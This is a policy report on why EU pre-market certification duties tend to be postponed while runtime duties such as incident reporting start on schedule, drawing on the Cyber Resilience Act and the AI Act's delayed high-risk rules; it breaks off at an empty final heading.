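# Why pre-market certification duties slip while runtime duties take effect first, and what this means for frontier AI

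## Pre-market duties, runtime duties and what it means for a date to slip

Product safety laws place two kinds of duty on companies. A company must meet pre-market duties, which legal writers often call "ex ante", before it may sell a product or put it into use. It must test the product, document the tests and in some cases wait for an outside examiner to sign off. Runtime duties apply while the product is in use, and cover monitoring, incident reporting, correction and recall. Laws on medical devices, cars, chemicals and, more recently, connected devices and AI systems combine both kinds.

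Runtime duties and pre-market duties in the same law often start on different dates. The runtime duties seem more likely to start on schedule, while legislatures often postpone the pre-market duties, sometimes by years. Whether this pattern is real, and what causes it, matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A law requiring developers to submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting) before releasing a model would create a pre-market duty. If that duty were postponed by three or four years, developers could release several generations of models before having to submit a safety case for any of them.

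### One product under both kinds of duty

A hypothetical example is an insulin pump that a patient wears on a belt and controls by radio from a phone app. In the EU, the pump falls under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation. The app does too, because software that its maker intends for a medical purpose is itself a medical device. An ordinary calendar program is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it.

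Before selling the pump, the maker first has to identify what could go wrong. The pump might deliver a dose twice, the radio link might drop halfway through an instruction, or a tired patient might misread the screen. For each hazard, the maker has to estimate the risk and then apply remedies in a fixed order: design the hazard out as far as possible, add protection such as alarms where some risk remains, and give users warnings and training about the rest. Because the pump works with a phone, the combination has to be safe, including the connection. The maker writes all of this up, with clinical evidence, in a technical file.

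The maker of a plain bandage could then declare for itself that the product complies. The maker of a pump that can kill its wearer needs a certificate from an outside body, which examines the maker's quality system and technical file. This is a certification duty, meaning a pre-market duty that a company meets only when an outside body has examined and approved the product or its maker. The maker must also enter the pump's details in an EU database. This is a filing duty, which the maker meets by submitting the information, without waiting for approval. Once it has the certificate, the maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the pump to show conformity with EU product rules, and starts selling.

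Fourteen months later, three patients complain that the pump repeated a dose after their phone lost the connection, and one of them has been in hospital. The runtime duties now apply. The maker must already have a surveillance system running so that someone reads the complaints. Article 87 of the regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires the maker to report serious incidents to the national authorities, except for expected side-effects already documented in the product information. It must also report any "field safety corrective action", such as a recall or a software fix made for safety reasons, including any it takes outside the EU. It must then update its risk analysis with what it has learned and, if necessary, change the design.

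Most duties are clearly either pre-market or runtime, but the boundary is a little blurred in practice. If a software fix changes how the pump doses, the maker may have to return to the outside body before releasing it. Under the surveillance chapter of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), that body also sees the periodic safety reports the maker writes while the pump is in use.

### Assessment, standards and assessors

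Most EU product laws follow a 2008 template, the New Legislative Framework. In *European product act*, a research briefing for the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) describes it as centred on the moment a product first goes on the market. Under this template, the legislature writes "essential requirements", which specify the result (for example, a medical pump must not overdose its wearer) and leave the technical solution open.

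Conformity assessment is the procedure by which the maker shows, before sale, that the product meets those requirements. The European Commission's manual for this body of law, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), sets out eight standard procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. Under module A the maker does every check itself. Under module B an outside body examines a specimen and certifies the type. Under module G the outside body verifies every item, and under module H it assesses the maker's whole quality system. The legislature picks the modules for each sector, and the Commission advises it to choose the least onerous ones that suit the risk.

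Harmonised standards supply the technical detail that the essential requirements leave out. European standards organisations draft them at the Commission's request, and their use is voluntary. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, any maker who follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. A maker without a standard must still comply and find its own way to prove it. Under some laws, a maker who follows a standard also doesn't need assessment by the outside body. Standards take six years to arrive on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

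The outside body is a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. It is often a commercial testing company. A member state may decline to designate a qualified candidate, and a designated body has to offer only one of the modules in a law. So a legislature can set the date from which makers need certificates without controlling how many organisations can issue them.

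The United States has no single equivalent of this system. The Food and Drug Administration, the federal agency for medicines and medical devices, would itself have to clear or approve the pump before sale. Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles against mandatory federal standards without advance government approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. Carmakers still have a pre-market duty, since they may not sell a car that fails the standards, but they do not have to wait for a certificate. An American car rule can therefore slip because carmakers are not ready or because the agency has not finished writing the standard, but not because there are too few assessors.

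### How an EU law takes effect

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt most major EU laws on a proposal from the Commission. A law enters into force after publication in the Official Journal, in many cases on the twentieth day. Companies do not have to obey it until its date of application, when authorities and courts can enforce the duties. According to the European Commission's *What to consider when legislation has been revised*, the date of application is the one that matters legally to manufacturers, and requirements within one law may start to apply on different dates.

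Lawyers call the gap between a law's entry into force and its date of application *vacatio legis*. *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains that the gap gives companies and authorities time to prepare their systems, procedures and documents. EASA adds that an authority may avoid a rush at the end by issuing certificates early and marking them as valid only from the date of application.

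For product laws, the gap is called the transition period, and the old rules continue to apply during it. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, the period lets manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies adjust without halting production, lets firms sell off stock, and gives standards organisations more time. Legally, a certification duty can start before the standards are finished, though a legislature may be unwilling to let that happen.

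When the transition ends, the new rules apply to each individual pump, not just to the model. A distributor who bought a pump before that date may still sell it to a patient afterwards, but a pump still in the maker's own warehouse must meet the new rules. Legislatures sometimes go further and give extra years under the old regime to legacy products, meaning those already lawfully on the market when a new pre-market duty arrives. Where a law lets makers choose between old and new rules during the transition, the CE marking shows conformity only with the rules the maker chose. Two pumps with the same marking may therefore satisfy different laws, and a buyer cannot tell from the marking which rules a pump meets.

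### What counts as delay

People use the word "delay" for very different situations. One is a planned stagger, where the legislature sets a later start date for some duties from the beginning, so the later date is no evidence that anything went wrong. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected products, has such a stagger. Under the text reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), incident reporting applies from September 2026 and most of the rest from December 2027.

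Postponing a date after enactment differs from setting a late date at the outset, because companies and the public could already rely on the original date. The EU postponed a date for medical devices, extending a transition due to end in May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG). *Article 113* of the EU AI Act now contains several starting dates from February 2025 onwards. The legislature enacted some of them at the outset and set others by amendment in 2026. The current text doesn't show which dates have moved, so a reader has to compare it with the law as first enacted.

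Sometimes a duty takes effect on schedule but little changes, because companies do not comply or authorities do not check. Ashton reports that an official sweep of online shops, with results from July 2025, found the manufacturer and safety information required by the General Product Safety Regulation on only 52% of listings, seven months after the regulation began to apply. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imported items in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had grown so fast. These figures come largely from the trade in cheap consumer goods and are a poor guide to products such as insulin pumps, but they show that a duty can apply on time and still be widely ignored. This can happen to a runtime duty as easily as to a pre-market one.

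### Measuring slip

Slip is the time between the date first enacted for a duty and the date on which it actually binds:

slip = actual binding date − first enacted date

Suppose a legislature adopts rules for connected medical devices in March 2030, with incident reporting to apply from 1 September 2031 and certification from 1 March 2033. Reporting starts on time, but in 2032 the legislature postpones certification to 1 March 2035, when it takes effect. Reporting has a slip of zero and certification has a slip of 24 months. The 18 months between the original dates were planned, so they do not count as slip, but patients go 42 months with reporting and no certification instead of 18.

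A duty "binds" here when authorities can enforce it, whether or not they do. If the definition required actual enforcement, an idle regulator and a postponed date would produce the same number. Showing weak enforcement requires separate evidence, such as inspections, fines and compliance rates.

Slip is measured from the enacted date, not the date in the Commission's proposal, because a proposal binds nobody and bargaining over dates is part of passing a law. This measure misses delay built into the original law. A legislature that expects trouble can enact a very long transition, and the slip will then be zero even if companies wait as long as they would under a law that was postponed twice. Any comparison should therefore include the length of the original transition alongside the slip.

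If the legislature moves the date for legacy products only, the same duty has one slip for new pumps and another for old ones. A slip is also not final until the date has passed, because the legislature may move a date more than once. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, can't be counted as on time before December 2027.

### The claim and what would count against it

This report examines whether legislatures schedule runtime duties to start before the pre-market duties in the same law, and whether, after enactment, they postpone the pre-market duties further while mostly leaving the runtime dates alone. Either pattern could occur without the other, since a law might start both kinds of duty on the same day and later postpone only certification, or stagger them and keep to every date.

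Laws that start both kinds of duty together, or start certification first, count against the claim that runtime duties are scheduled first. Starting with certification is sometimes natural, because a wholly new type of product can't be monitored in use until someone has allowed it onto the market.

The claim that pre-market duties tend to be postponed more than runtime duties would be weaker if pre-market dates held, if runtime dates slipped just as far, or if amendments delayed whole laws at once, since that delays both kinds of duty equally. A single certification duty that took effect on time would not refute this tendency, but it would show that slipping is avoidable, and it would be worth finding out what was different about that case.

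Even if pre-market duties clearly slip more than runtime duties, the type of duty may not be the cause. If legislatures schedule pre-market duties later, opponents have more time to lobby against them, and more elections and economic shocks can occur before they take effect. Any duty with a distant date might slip for these reasons, whatever it requires. Comparing duties with transition periods of similar length would test this, but that is hard to do with so few laws. Delays are also easier to find than dates that hold, because a postponement produces an amending act and a good deal of commentary. A collection of cases that starts from well-known delays will therefore make delay look more common than it is.

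## What each kind of duty needs before it can start: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Certification needs more groundwork than incident reporting. Before a manufacturer can get a certificate, someone must decide what assessors have to check, and an assessor must then qualify to issue certificates. To report an incident, a manufacturer only needs to know what counts as an incident, when the report is due and whom to tell.

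The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the clearest case because it puts both kinds of duty on the same companies for the same products and starts them fifteen months apart. It covers connected hardware and software, from baby monitors and door locks to operating systems. Before selling a product, the maker must assess its security risks, design it to meet a list of essential requirements and show that it meets them. After the sale, the maker's duties include telling the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product.

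### From a standard to a certificate

Most products under the Act need no outside examiner, and their makers may assess them alone. For a firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network, the maker must go to a notified body or, where a suitable scheme exists, obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate. The route through a notified body has six steps:

1. Standards organisations write a technical standard for firewalls. The Act itself only specifies results, such as protection from unauthorised access, and an assessor needs something more specific to test against.
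2. Accreditation bodies settle what an assessor of firewalls must be able to do. The Act requires independence from the maker, trained staff, written procedures and liability insurance, and someone has to turn these into checks that a testing company can pass or fail.
3. Member states designate assessors. A testing company applies to its national authority, which notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not, and until then the company may not act as a notified body.
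4. The maker submits a complete application. It has to document the risk assessment and the means by which the firewall meets each requirement, in a language the notified body accepts.
5. The notified body carries out the assessment, either of the product type or of the maker's whole quality system. If it finds a requirement unmet, it must demand corrections and withhold the certificate.
6. The notified body issues the certificate, and the maker can start selling.

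Notified bodies could legally start without the standard, but each would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" security means, and manufacturers would have little idea in advance what would pass.

### What a report needs

Reporting under the Act needs a trigger, a deadline and a recipient. One trigger is an actively exploited vulnerability. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes this as a flaw that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission, according to reliable evidence. The other trigger is a severe incident, such as one that lets malicious code run in a customer's network.

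The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either event, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. The maker submits all of these through a single online platform to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the maker takes its cybersecurity decisions. The maker must also inform affected users.

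An early warning can contain very little. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, lists the fields of the reporting form, and at the 24-hour stage the descriptions of the flaw, the exploit and any remedy are all optional. A maker can therefore comply while it still understands little of what has happened. An application for a certificate, by contrast, has to be complete before the assessor can finish.

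### Five prerequisites and two

A firewall maker can get its certificate only after five earlier steps are complete. The legislature, by contrast, writes the reporting deadline into the law, so the deadline is ready as soon as the law is. A usable explanation of what counts as a reportable event and a system to receive reports can still be late.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each prerequisite has an 80% chance of being ready on time, and that they are independent, so that a delay in one says nothing about the others. The chance that all of them are ready is then the product of the separate chances:

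certification: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

reporting: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The longer chain is likely to finish late even though each of its steps is likely to be on time. For a five-step chain to have the same 64% chance of finishing on time as a two-step chain, each step would need a chance of a little over 91%.

The 33% figure assumes that the steps are independent, which is a strong assumption. If one overstretched ministry were responsible for every step, the steps would tend to be late or on time together. In the extreme case, both chains would be on time 80% of the time, regardless of how many steps they have. Real prerequisites probably share some causes of delay, and to that extent 33% is too low.

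### Why a queue does worse

On the other hand, real prerequisites depend on one another. An accreditation body cannot finish its checks until it knows which tests the standard requires, a testing company needs accreditation before most member states will designate it, and a maker cannot apply to a notified body until one exists.

Suppose that each late step is six months late and that the timetable has no slack. If the five steps ran side by side, the total delay would average about four months and never exceed six. If each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up, so the average rises to six months and there is a 26% chance of being at least a year late.

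The chance of being on time also falls because steps that must happen one after another have to share the transition period. A committee with an 80% chance of finishing in three years has a lower chance of finishing in seven months, roughly its share if five steps split the three years equally. In practice, people recover some of this time by overlapping steps, for instance by training assessors on draft standards.

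Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a late standard also makes the later assessment step harder. The Act puts smart door locks, browsers, password managers and routers in class I of its "important" products. A lock maker may assess its own product if it follows a harmonised standard in full. If no such standard exists, it has to go to a notified body, which is an outside assessor. A delay in the standard for locks would therefore send many lock makers to notified bodies at about the same time, where they would compete with firewall makers for assessments.

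The European Union left some ways round this. The Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as a standard. This is deliberately a late fallback, available only if the standards organisations have refused the request, missed their deadline or delivered something inadequate, and no published standard is expected within a reasonable period. A class I maker with a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate would also not need the notified body, and makers of open-source products in the listed categories may assess themselves if they publish their technical documentation.

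### The timetable in the Act

The Act entered into force in December 2024. Its provisions apply in the order of the chain, starting with the rules for assessors and ending with conformity assessment.

| Step | Date in the Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission rules on when a CSIRT may delay passing on a report | 11 December 2025 | Adopted that day |
| Rules for designating notified bodies start to apply | 11 June 2026 | In application |
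| Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Started on that date |
| Member states to aim for enough notified bodies | 11 December 2026 | Date not reached |
| Conformity assessment and most other duties | 11 December 2027 | Date not reached |

The reporting duty also covers products within the Act's scope that are already on sale, so the maker of a router sold in 2020 has to report if attackers exploit it in 2027. The design and assessment requirements apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Reporting on old products costs little because makers don't have to change them, whereas applying the design requirements would force makers to rebuild or withdraw them.

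Some runtime duties in the Act start late. According to Werry and colleagues, a maker that reports a flaw has no strict obligation to fix it until December 2027, when the duty to handle vulnerabilities through security updates begins. One likely reason is that makers can only be sure of delivering updates to products designed to receive them, and that design requirement starts on the same day. Open-source stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it, also have until December 2027 to start reporting, although their reports would go to the same platform as makers' reports. The number of prerequisites therefore cannot explain every date in the Act.

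### The reporting platform

The platform was the prerequisite most likely to delay reporting. ENISA had to build it and hired a contractor through a public tender to help, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. ENISA told the Commission's expert group on 10 June that the platform was on track, according to the minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group* (2026). The national CSIRTs and an outside contractor were still testing it, and members of the expert group were to join them in July.

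ENISA's reporting platform was still not live on 29 June, less than eleven weeks before the reporting duty began. *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), published by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, noted that the 24-hour deadline would run from when a maker became aware of a flaw, whether or not the platform was ready. A further delay would have left makers legally required to report without an official way to do so.

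ENISA opened the platform on 11 September, the day the duty began, and had published its address only the day before. The Act lets makers report other vulnerabilities voluntarily, but the platform did not yet support this, and ENISA gave no date for adding it. Makers also could not connect their own systems to the platform, so someone has to type each notification into a form. The tutorial videos ENISA had promised were missing on the first day too, as cyberresilienceact.eu noted, although ENISA has since published one.

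Reporting could start on time partly because ENISA could postpone the reporting platform's extra features and still receive the mandatory reports. A notified body, however, cannot issue a certificate until it has completed the assessment.

A CSIRT has to verify that the person filing a report represents the maker, a process that takes time and varies between countries. ENISA lets people report while they wait, but an unverified account can submit only a limited number of notifications. ENISA set the limit at ten in August and doubled it before launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Capped an Unverified SRP Account at Ten Notifications* (2026). To reduce the CSIRTs' workload, ENISA also advises makers to register only when they have something to report.

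The first weeks seem to have passed without a visible breakdown, though there is little evidence either way. Three days after the launch, Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was live and the 24-hour duty was in effect. ENISA upgraded the software on 20 October and again on 4 November, and after the second upgrade its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page said the manuals were still being updated. The page gives no count of notifications. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are both due by September 2028, so outsiders may not learn for some time how many makers are reporting.

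Makers' duty to report exploited flaws started on time, but authorities may not be able to fully enforce it until fifteen months later. The European Union brought forward only the article on makers' reporting and the chapter on notified bodies, so on a literal reading the chapter on market surveillance and enforcement applies only from December 2027. ENISA reads the dates just as literally for open-source stewards, whose reporting duty sits in a different article. A maker that failed to report an exploited flaw in October 2026 would have broken the law, but the authorities might have had to find powers elsewhere to act.

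### Standards and assessors in late 2026

The Commission asked three European organisations for standards in February 2025. The first appeared 21 months later, on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That is fast for a European standard, but it left less than 13 months before conformity assessment begins. The standard covers general principles, such as how to manage security risks from design to the end of support. More than 30 others are in preparation, including those for individual types of product.

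A lock maker is mostly waiting for a product standard. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, put 17 of these out for public enquiry in August 2026, including standards for firewalls, routers, browsers and smart home security systems. Comments on some of them were open until mid-November, and ETSI expected final versions by December. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until its reference is published in the Official Journal, and the Commission did not mention a published reference when it announced the first standard.

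If the remaining standards arrive on ETSI's schedule and the Commission accepts them quickly, makers of listed products will have most of 2027 to apply them. If a few need redrafting, makers of the products they cover will have a few months, and some will have to look for a notified body instead. Standards were also missing for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules.

Assessors are a little behind the standards, as expected, since they are normally accredited against them. By June 2026 all member states intended to rely on accreditation, and the Commission was suggesting ways to accredit testing companies against substitutes where the standards were not yet available. ENISA had only just published its description of the technical competence assessors need. Testing and certification companies seemed interested, since about 300 of their representatives had attended a Commission event in April.

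Members of the expert group still expected competition for notified bodies to grow. They expected most requests to be for examination of a product type, and thought some manufacturers allowed to assess their own products might want an outside opinion anyway. The Act only requires member states to "strive" for a sufficient number of bodies by 11 December 2026, so a shortfall has no automatic consequence. The EU has already had a similar shortage with medical devices.

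### A planned gap

The legislature planned the fifteen-month gap between reporting and conformity assessment, setting both dates when it adopted the Act in 2024. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced on the website SpringLex, the reason is that companies need enough time to adapt. The start date for makers' reporting has not slipped, and the date for conformity assessment has not slipped so far.

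The Act is good evidence of a legislature scheduling a reporting duty ahead of a certification duty. It is not yet evidence that certification duties are more likely to be postponed afterwards, though the state of the standards suggests how that might happen. Even without the standards, makers of listed products would still have to obtain certificates. If there were too few notified bodies, some makers could not lawfully sell new products, and this would create pressure to move the date.

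That pressure was not yet obvious in late 2026. The minutes of the expert group's June discussions on standards and assessment record many practical questions but no call for a later date. CircleID's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act Regime*, an opinion post on an internet-policy site, argues for replacing the Act with a streamlined successor, and a later CircleID post, *Unfolding Forensics of a Lawfare Train Wreck*, attacks the Act's standards and reporting rules. Neither post is a request from an industry body for more time. In July 2026 the Commission restated the December 2027 date in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance came out a little earlier than the Commission had told the expert group to expect.

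## Missing technical standards: the high-risk rules of the EU AI Act

Unfinished technical standards helped delay the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These rules contain the Act's heaviest duties, most of which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks before that date, the legislature adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The Cyber Resilience Act's date for conformity assessment has held so far, although most of its standards are also unfinished.

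Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit applications (European Commission, *AI Act* page). These are the stand-alone systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the uses. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need outside assessment under older laws, such as the AI in a surgical robot. A system's provider is the company that develops and sells it, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its work.

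### What "appropriate" accuracy means

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it has an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose a company tests its CV-sorting software on 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is right about 950 applicants, so it is 95% accurate in the statistical sense. A program that finds 40 of the 50 suitable applicants and wrongly accepts 60 others is right about 930, or 93%, so it scores lower even though it is far more useful.

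The company could choose another measure, such as the share of suitable applicants the program finds (80%) or the share of its picks who are suitable (40%). The Act doesn't specify which measure to use, how high the figure should be, who judges whether an applicant is "suitable", or whether to test men and women separately, so the company would have to decide.

The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. It asks for standards that require providers to choose an accuracy measure, declare it and test it reliably, taking into account the risks to people. Where justified, the standards should also set measures and levels for particular kinds of system.

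Risk management is vague in a similar way. The Commission's definition of risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The maker of an insulin pump can count overdoses and rank them by how badly they injure patients. But if a hiring program unfairly rejects someone, that person may never find out, and there is no agreed scale for the severity of the harm.

A provider may legally proceed without a standard, but it risks an authority later disagreeing with its choices. This risk applies even to providers that assess their own systems. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can need a notified body (an outside assessor). Providers assess all the others themselves, so a shortage of assessors cannot explain why the duties for those systems slipped. For facial recognition, as for smart locks under the Cyber Resilience Act, providers must use a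 notified body if there is no standard, unless the Commission has issued common specifications.

### How a standard gets legal effect

For AI, the European Commission sent its request to CEN, which covers most fields, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, and both accepted. Their joint committee drafts a standard and puts it out for public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote on the final version. The Commission then reviews the standard, as it explained in reply to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, and publishes the reference in the Official Journal if it is satisfied. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a review of substance, to check whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

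The first AI standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. The draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2026), and voting closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to the Digital Policy Alert database. The last stage took three months, and the whole process from public enquiry to legal effect took eleven and a half.

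Drafting takes longer still, partly because the Commission set strict conditions. Each standard must list the legal requirements it covers and must not contradict the Act's definitions. The committee also could not simply adopt an existing international standard. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, had been available since December 2023, but the Commission's AI Office found in May 2024 that it did not fully match the final text of the Act, according to Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

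### Two missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025 because the legislature had since changed the Act and the subject was new and technically complex.

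The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It seems unrealistic, since CEN and CENELEC had up to two months to submit an updated work plan, which could have left about a week between the plan and the finished standards. They missed both deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026. Smith reported that CEN and CENELEC had already said they would adopt the standards in 2026.

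The Commission had allowed less than two years for the standards, but the first harmonised standard took legal effect almost three and a half years after the original request. This was ten weeks after the original start date for stand-alone systems, so if that date had held, providers would have had no harmonised standard when the rules began to apply.

EN 18286, the first standard to arrive, also leaves the questions about accuracy open. It covers how a provider organises its work, keeps documents and controls a system over its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect with the words "This standard changes everything". A provider of CV-sorting software could follow every clause and still not know how accurate the software has to be.

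In July 2026, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging that were out for public consultation. Drafts on bias and data quality were due to follow in September. If those two take as long to get from consultation to legal effect as EN 18286 did, they will have legal effect between mid-August and mid-September 2027. This guess rests on a single case, and a first standard may be slower than later ones. The Commission's request for the standards, as it stood in June 2025, expires in February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

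### The postponement

The European Union delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Counted from the Act's entry into force in August 2024, the transition period grew from 24 to 40 months for stand-alone systems and from 36 to 48 months for AI in products.

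The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The legislature explains the delay in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that give its reasons. According to recital 2, standards and national systems for governance and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Recital 40 adds that common specifications, alternative guidance and national authorities were also late. According to the recitals, keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than was justified and put the effective start of the rules at risk.

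Late standards therefore explain only part of the postponement. The Commission was responsible for the guidance and any common specifications, and the member states for naming authorities. The governments that had been slow to name them also sit in the Council, which had to agree to the postponement. Even if the standards had arrived in April 2025, companies in some countries would still have faced rules with no authority to apply them.

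### A start date tied to the standards

The postponement began with the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, which linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission decided that enough support existed, the rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for AI in products. If it never made that decision, the rules would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

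Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the two backstop dates. The maximum delay stayed the same, but the rules could no longer take effect before those dates. An earlier start had been unlikely for stand-alone systems, because the Commission would have had to declare the support adequate before June 2027, though it could have relied on guidance instead of standards.

The recitals don't discuss the abandoned link, but recital 40 stresses legal certainty, which a floating date does little to provide. A provider could have had as little as six months' notice. The Commission would also have judged whether its own guidance was good enough. Companies that send staff to the standards committee would have had a reason to work slowly, since an unfinished standard could keep the rules from starting early. The backstops would have limited that incentive but not removed it.

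A fixed date avoids these problems, but it can once again arrive before the standards do. The legislature addressed this risk only in recital 40, which says the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time. If the standards are late again in autumn 2027, the obvious response will be another amendment.

### Systems already on sale

The AI Act's grace period applies by model, whereas most EU product laws apply theirs to individual items. According to recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date may keep selling the same type and model without new certification or other additional requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the provider must comply in full.

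For example, a company could sell a credit-scoring program to one bank in November 2027 and the same version to twenty more banks in 2029. None of those sales would trigger the high-risk rules. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The later start date also brings any model that a provider launches between August 2026 and December 2027 into the grace period. The 16-month postponement can therefore have effects that last well beyond 16 months. How long they last depends on how often providers redesign their software and how strictly authorities interpret "significant", which nobody can know yet.

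As worded, the exemption applies to deployers as well as providers. It covers the whole Act except the bans on certain practices, so it removes duties that apply after a system is on the market as well as those that apply before. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, the maker of an old router must report attacks on it but never has to redesign it.

### Runtime duties that slipped too

The European Union postponed three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems together. They define "high-risk", set the technical requirements and list the duties of the companies involved, including runtime duties. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system while they use it, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Providers must correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

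Some of these duties depend on the pre-market ones. A deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, which the Act doesn't require the provider to write until the rules start. The deployer can also keep logs only if the system produces them. But a bank can notice that its credit-scoring program has begun rejecting everyone in one town, and tell the provider, without a European standard. The recitals explain the delay by reference to standards and authorities, and don't address whether deployers' duties could have started on their own.

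Providers' duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents are in a different chapter, which the legislature did not postpone. On paper, they have applied since 2 August 2026. However, they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply to any of them before December 2027. On the most natural reading, no system is legally high-risk yet, so the duties do not yet cover any system. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for providers' monitoring plans, which fits this reading.

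| Duty | Date first enacted | Date it binds | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Transparency duties, for most systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Pre-market requirements, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Monitoring and log-keeping by deployers, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
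| Incident reporting by providers, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, in effect | 16 months |

The legislature delayed runtime and pre-market duties for high-risk AI by the same amount of time, which counts against the claim that runtime duties tend to start on schedule. The duties that kept their start dates were those that do not depend on the high-risk category. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that enforcement and the new transparency rules began on 2 August 2026. As a small exception, providers of generative AI already on sale got four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output as artificial. The legislature also did not change the start date of the separate duties on general-purpose AI models.

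The Cyber Resilience Act shows that a law can separate runtime duties from pre-market duties. Its reporting duty covers connected products in general, including those that need no certificate, so the legislature could start it early. The AI Act's runtime duties for high-risk systems depend on the definition of high-risk in the pre-market chapter. To start them on time, the legislature would have had to keep that definition in force while postponing the technical requirements.

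The same amending regulation added a ninth ban, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after adoption. For a general-purpose image generator, the test includes whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording is about as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, but the legislature did not wait for a standard. One likely reason is that providers can comply with the ban without completing a conformity assessment, though political urgency must have helped too.

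### Arguments over the delay

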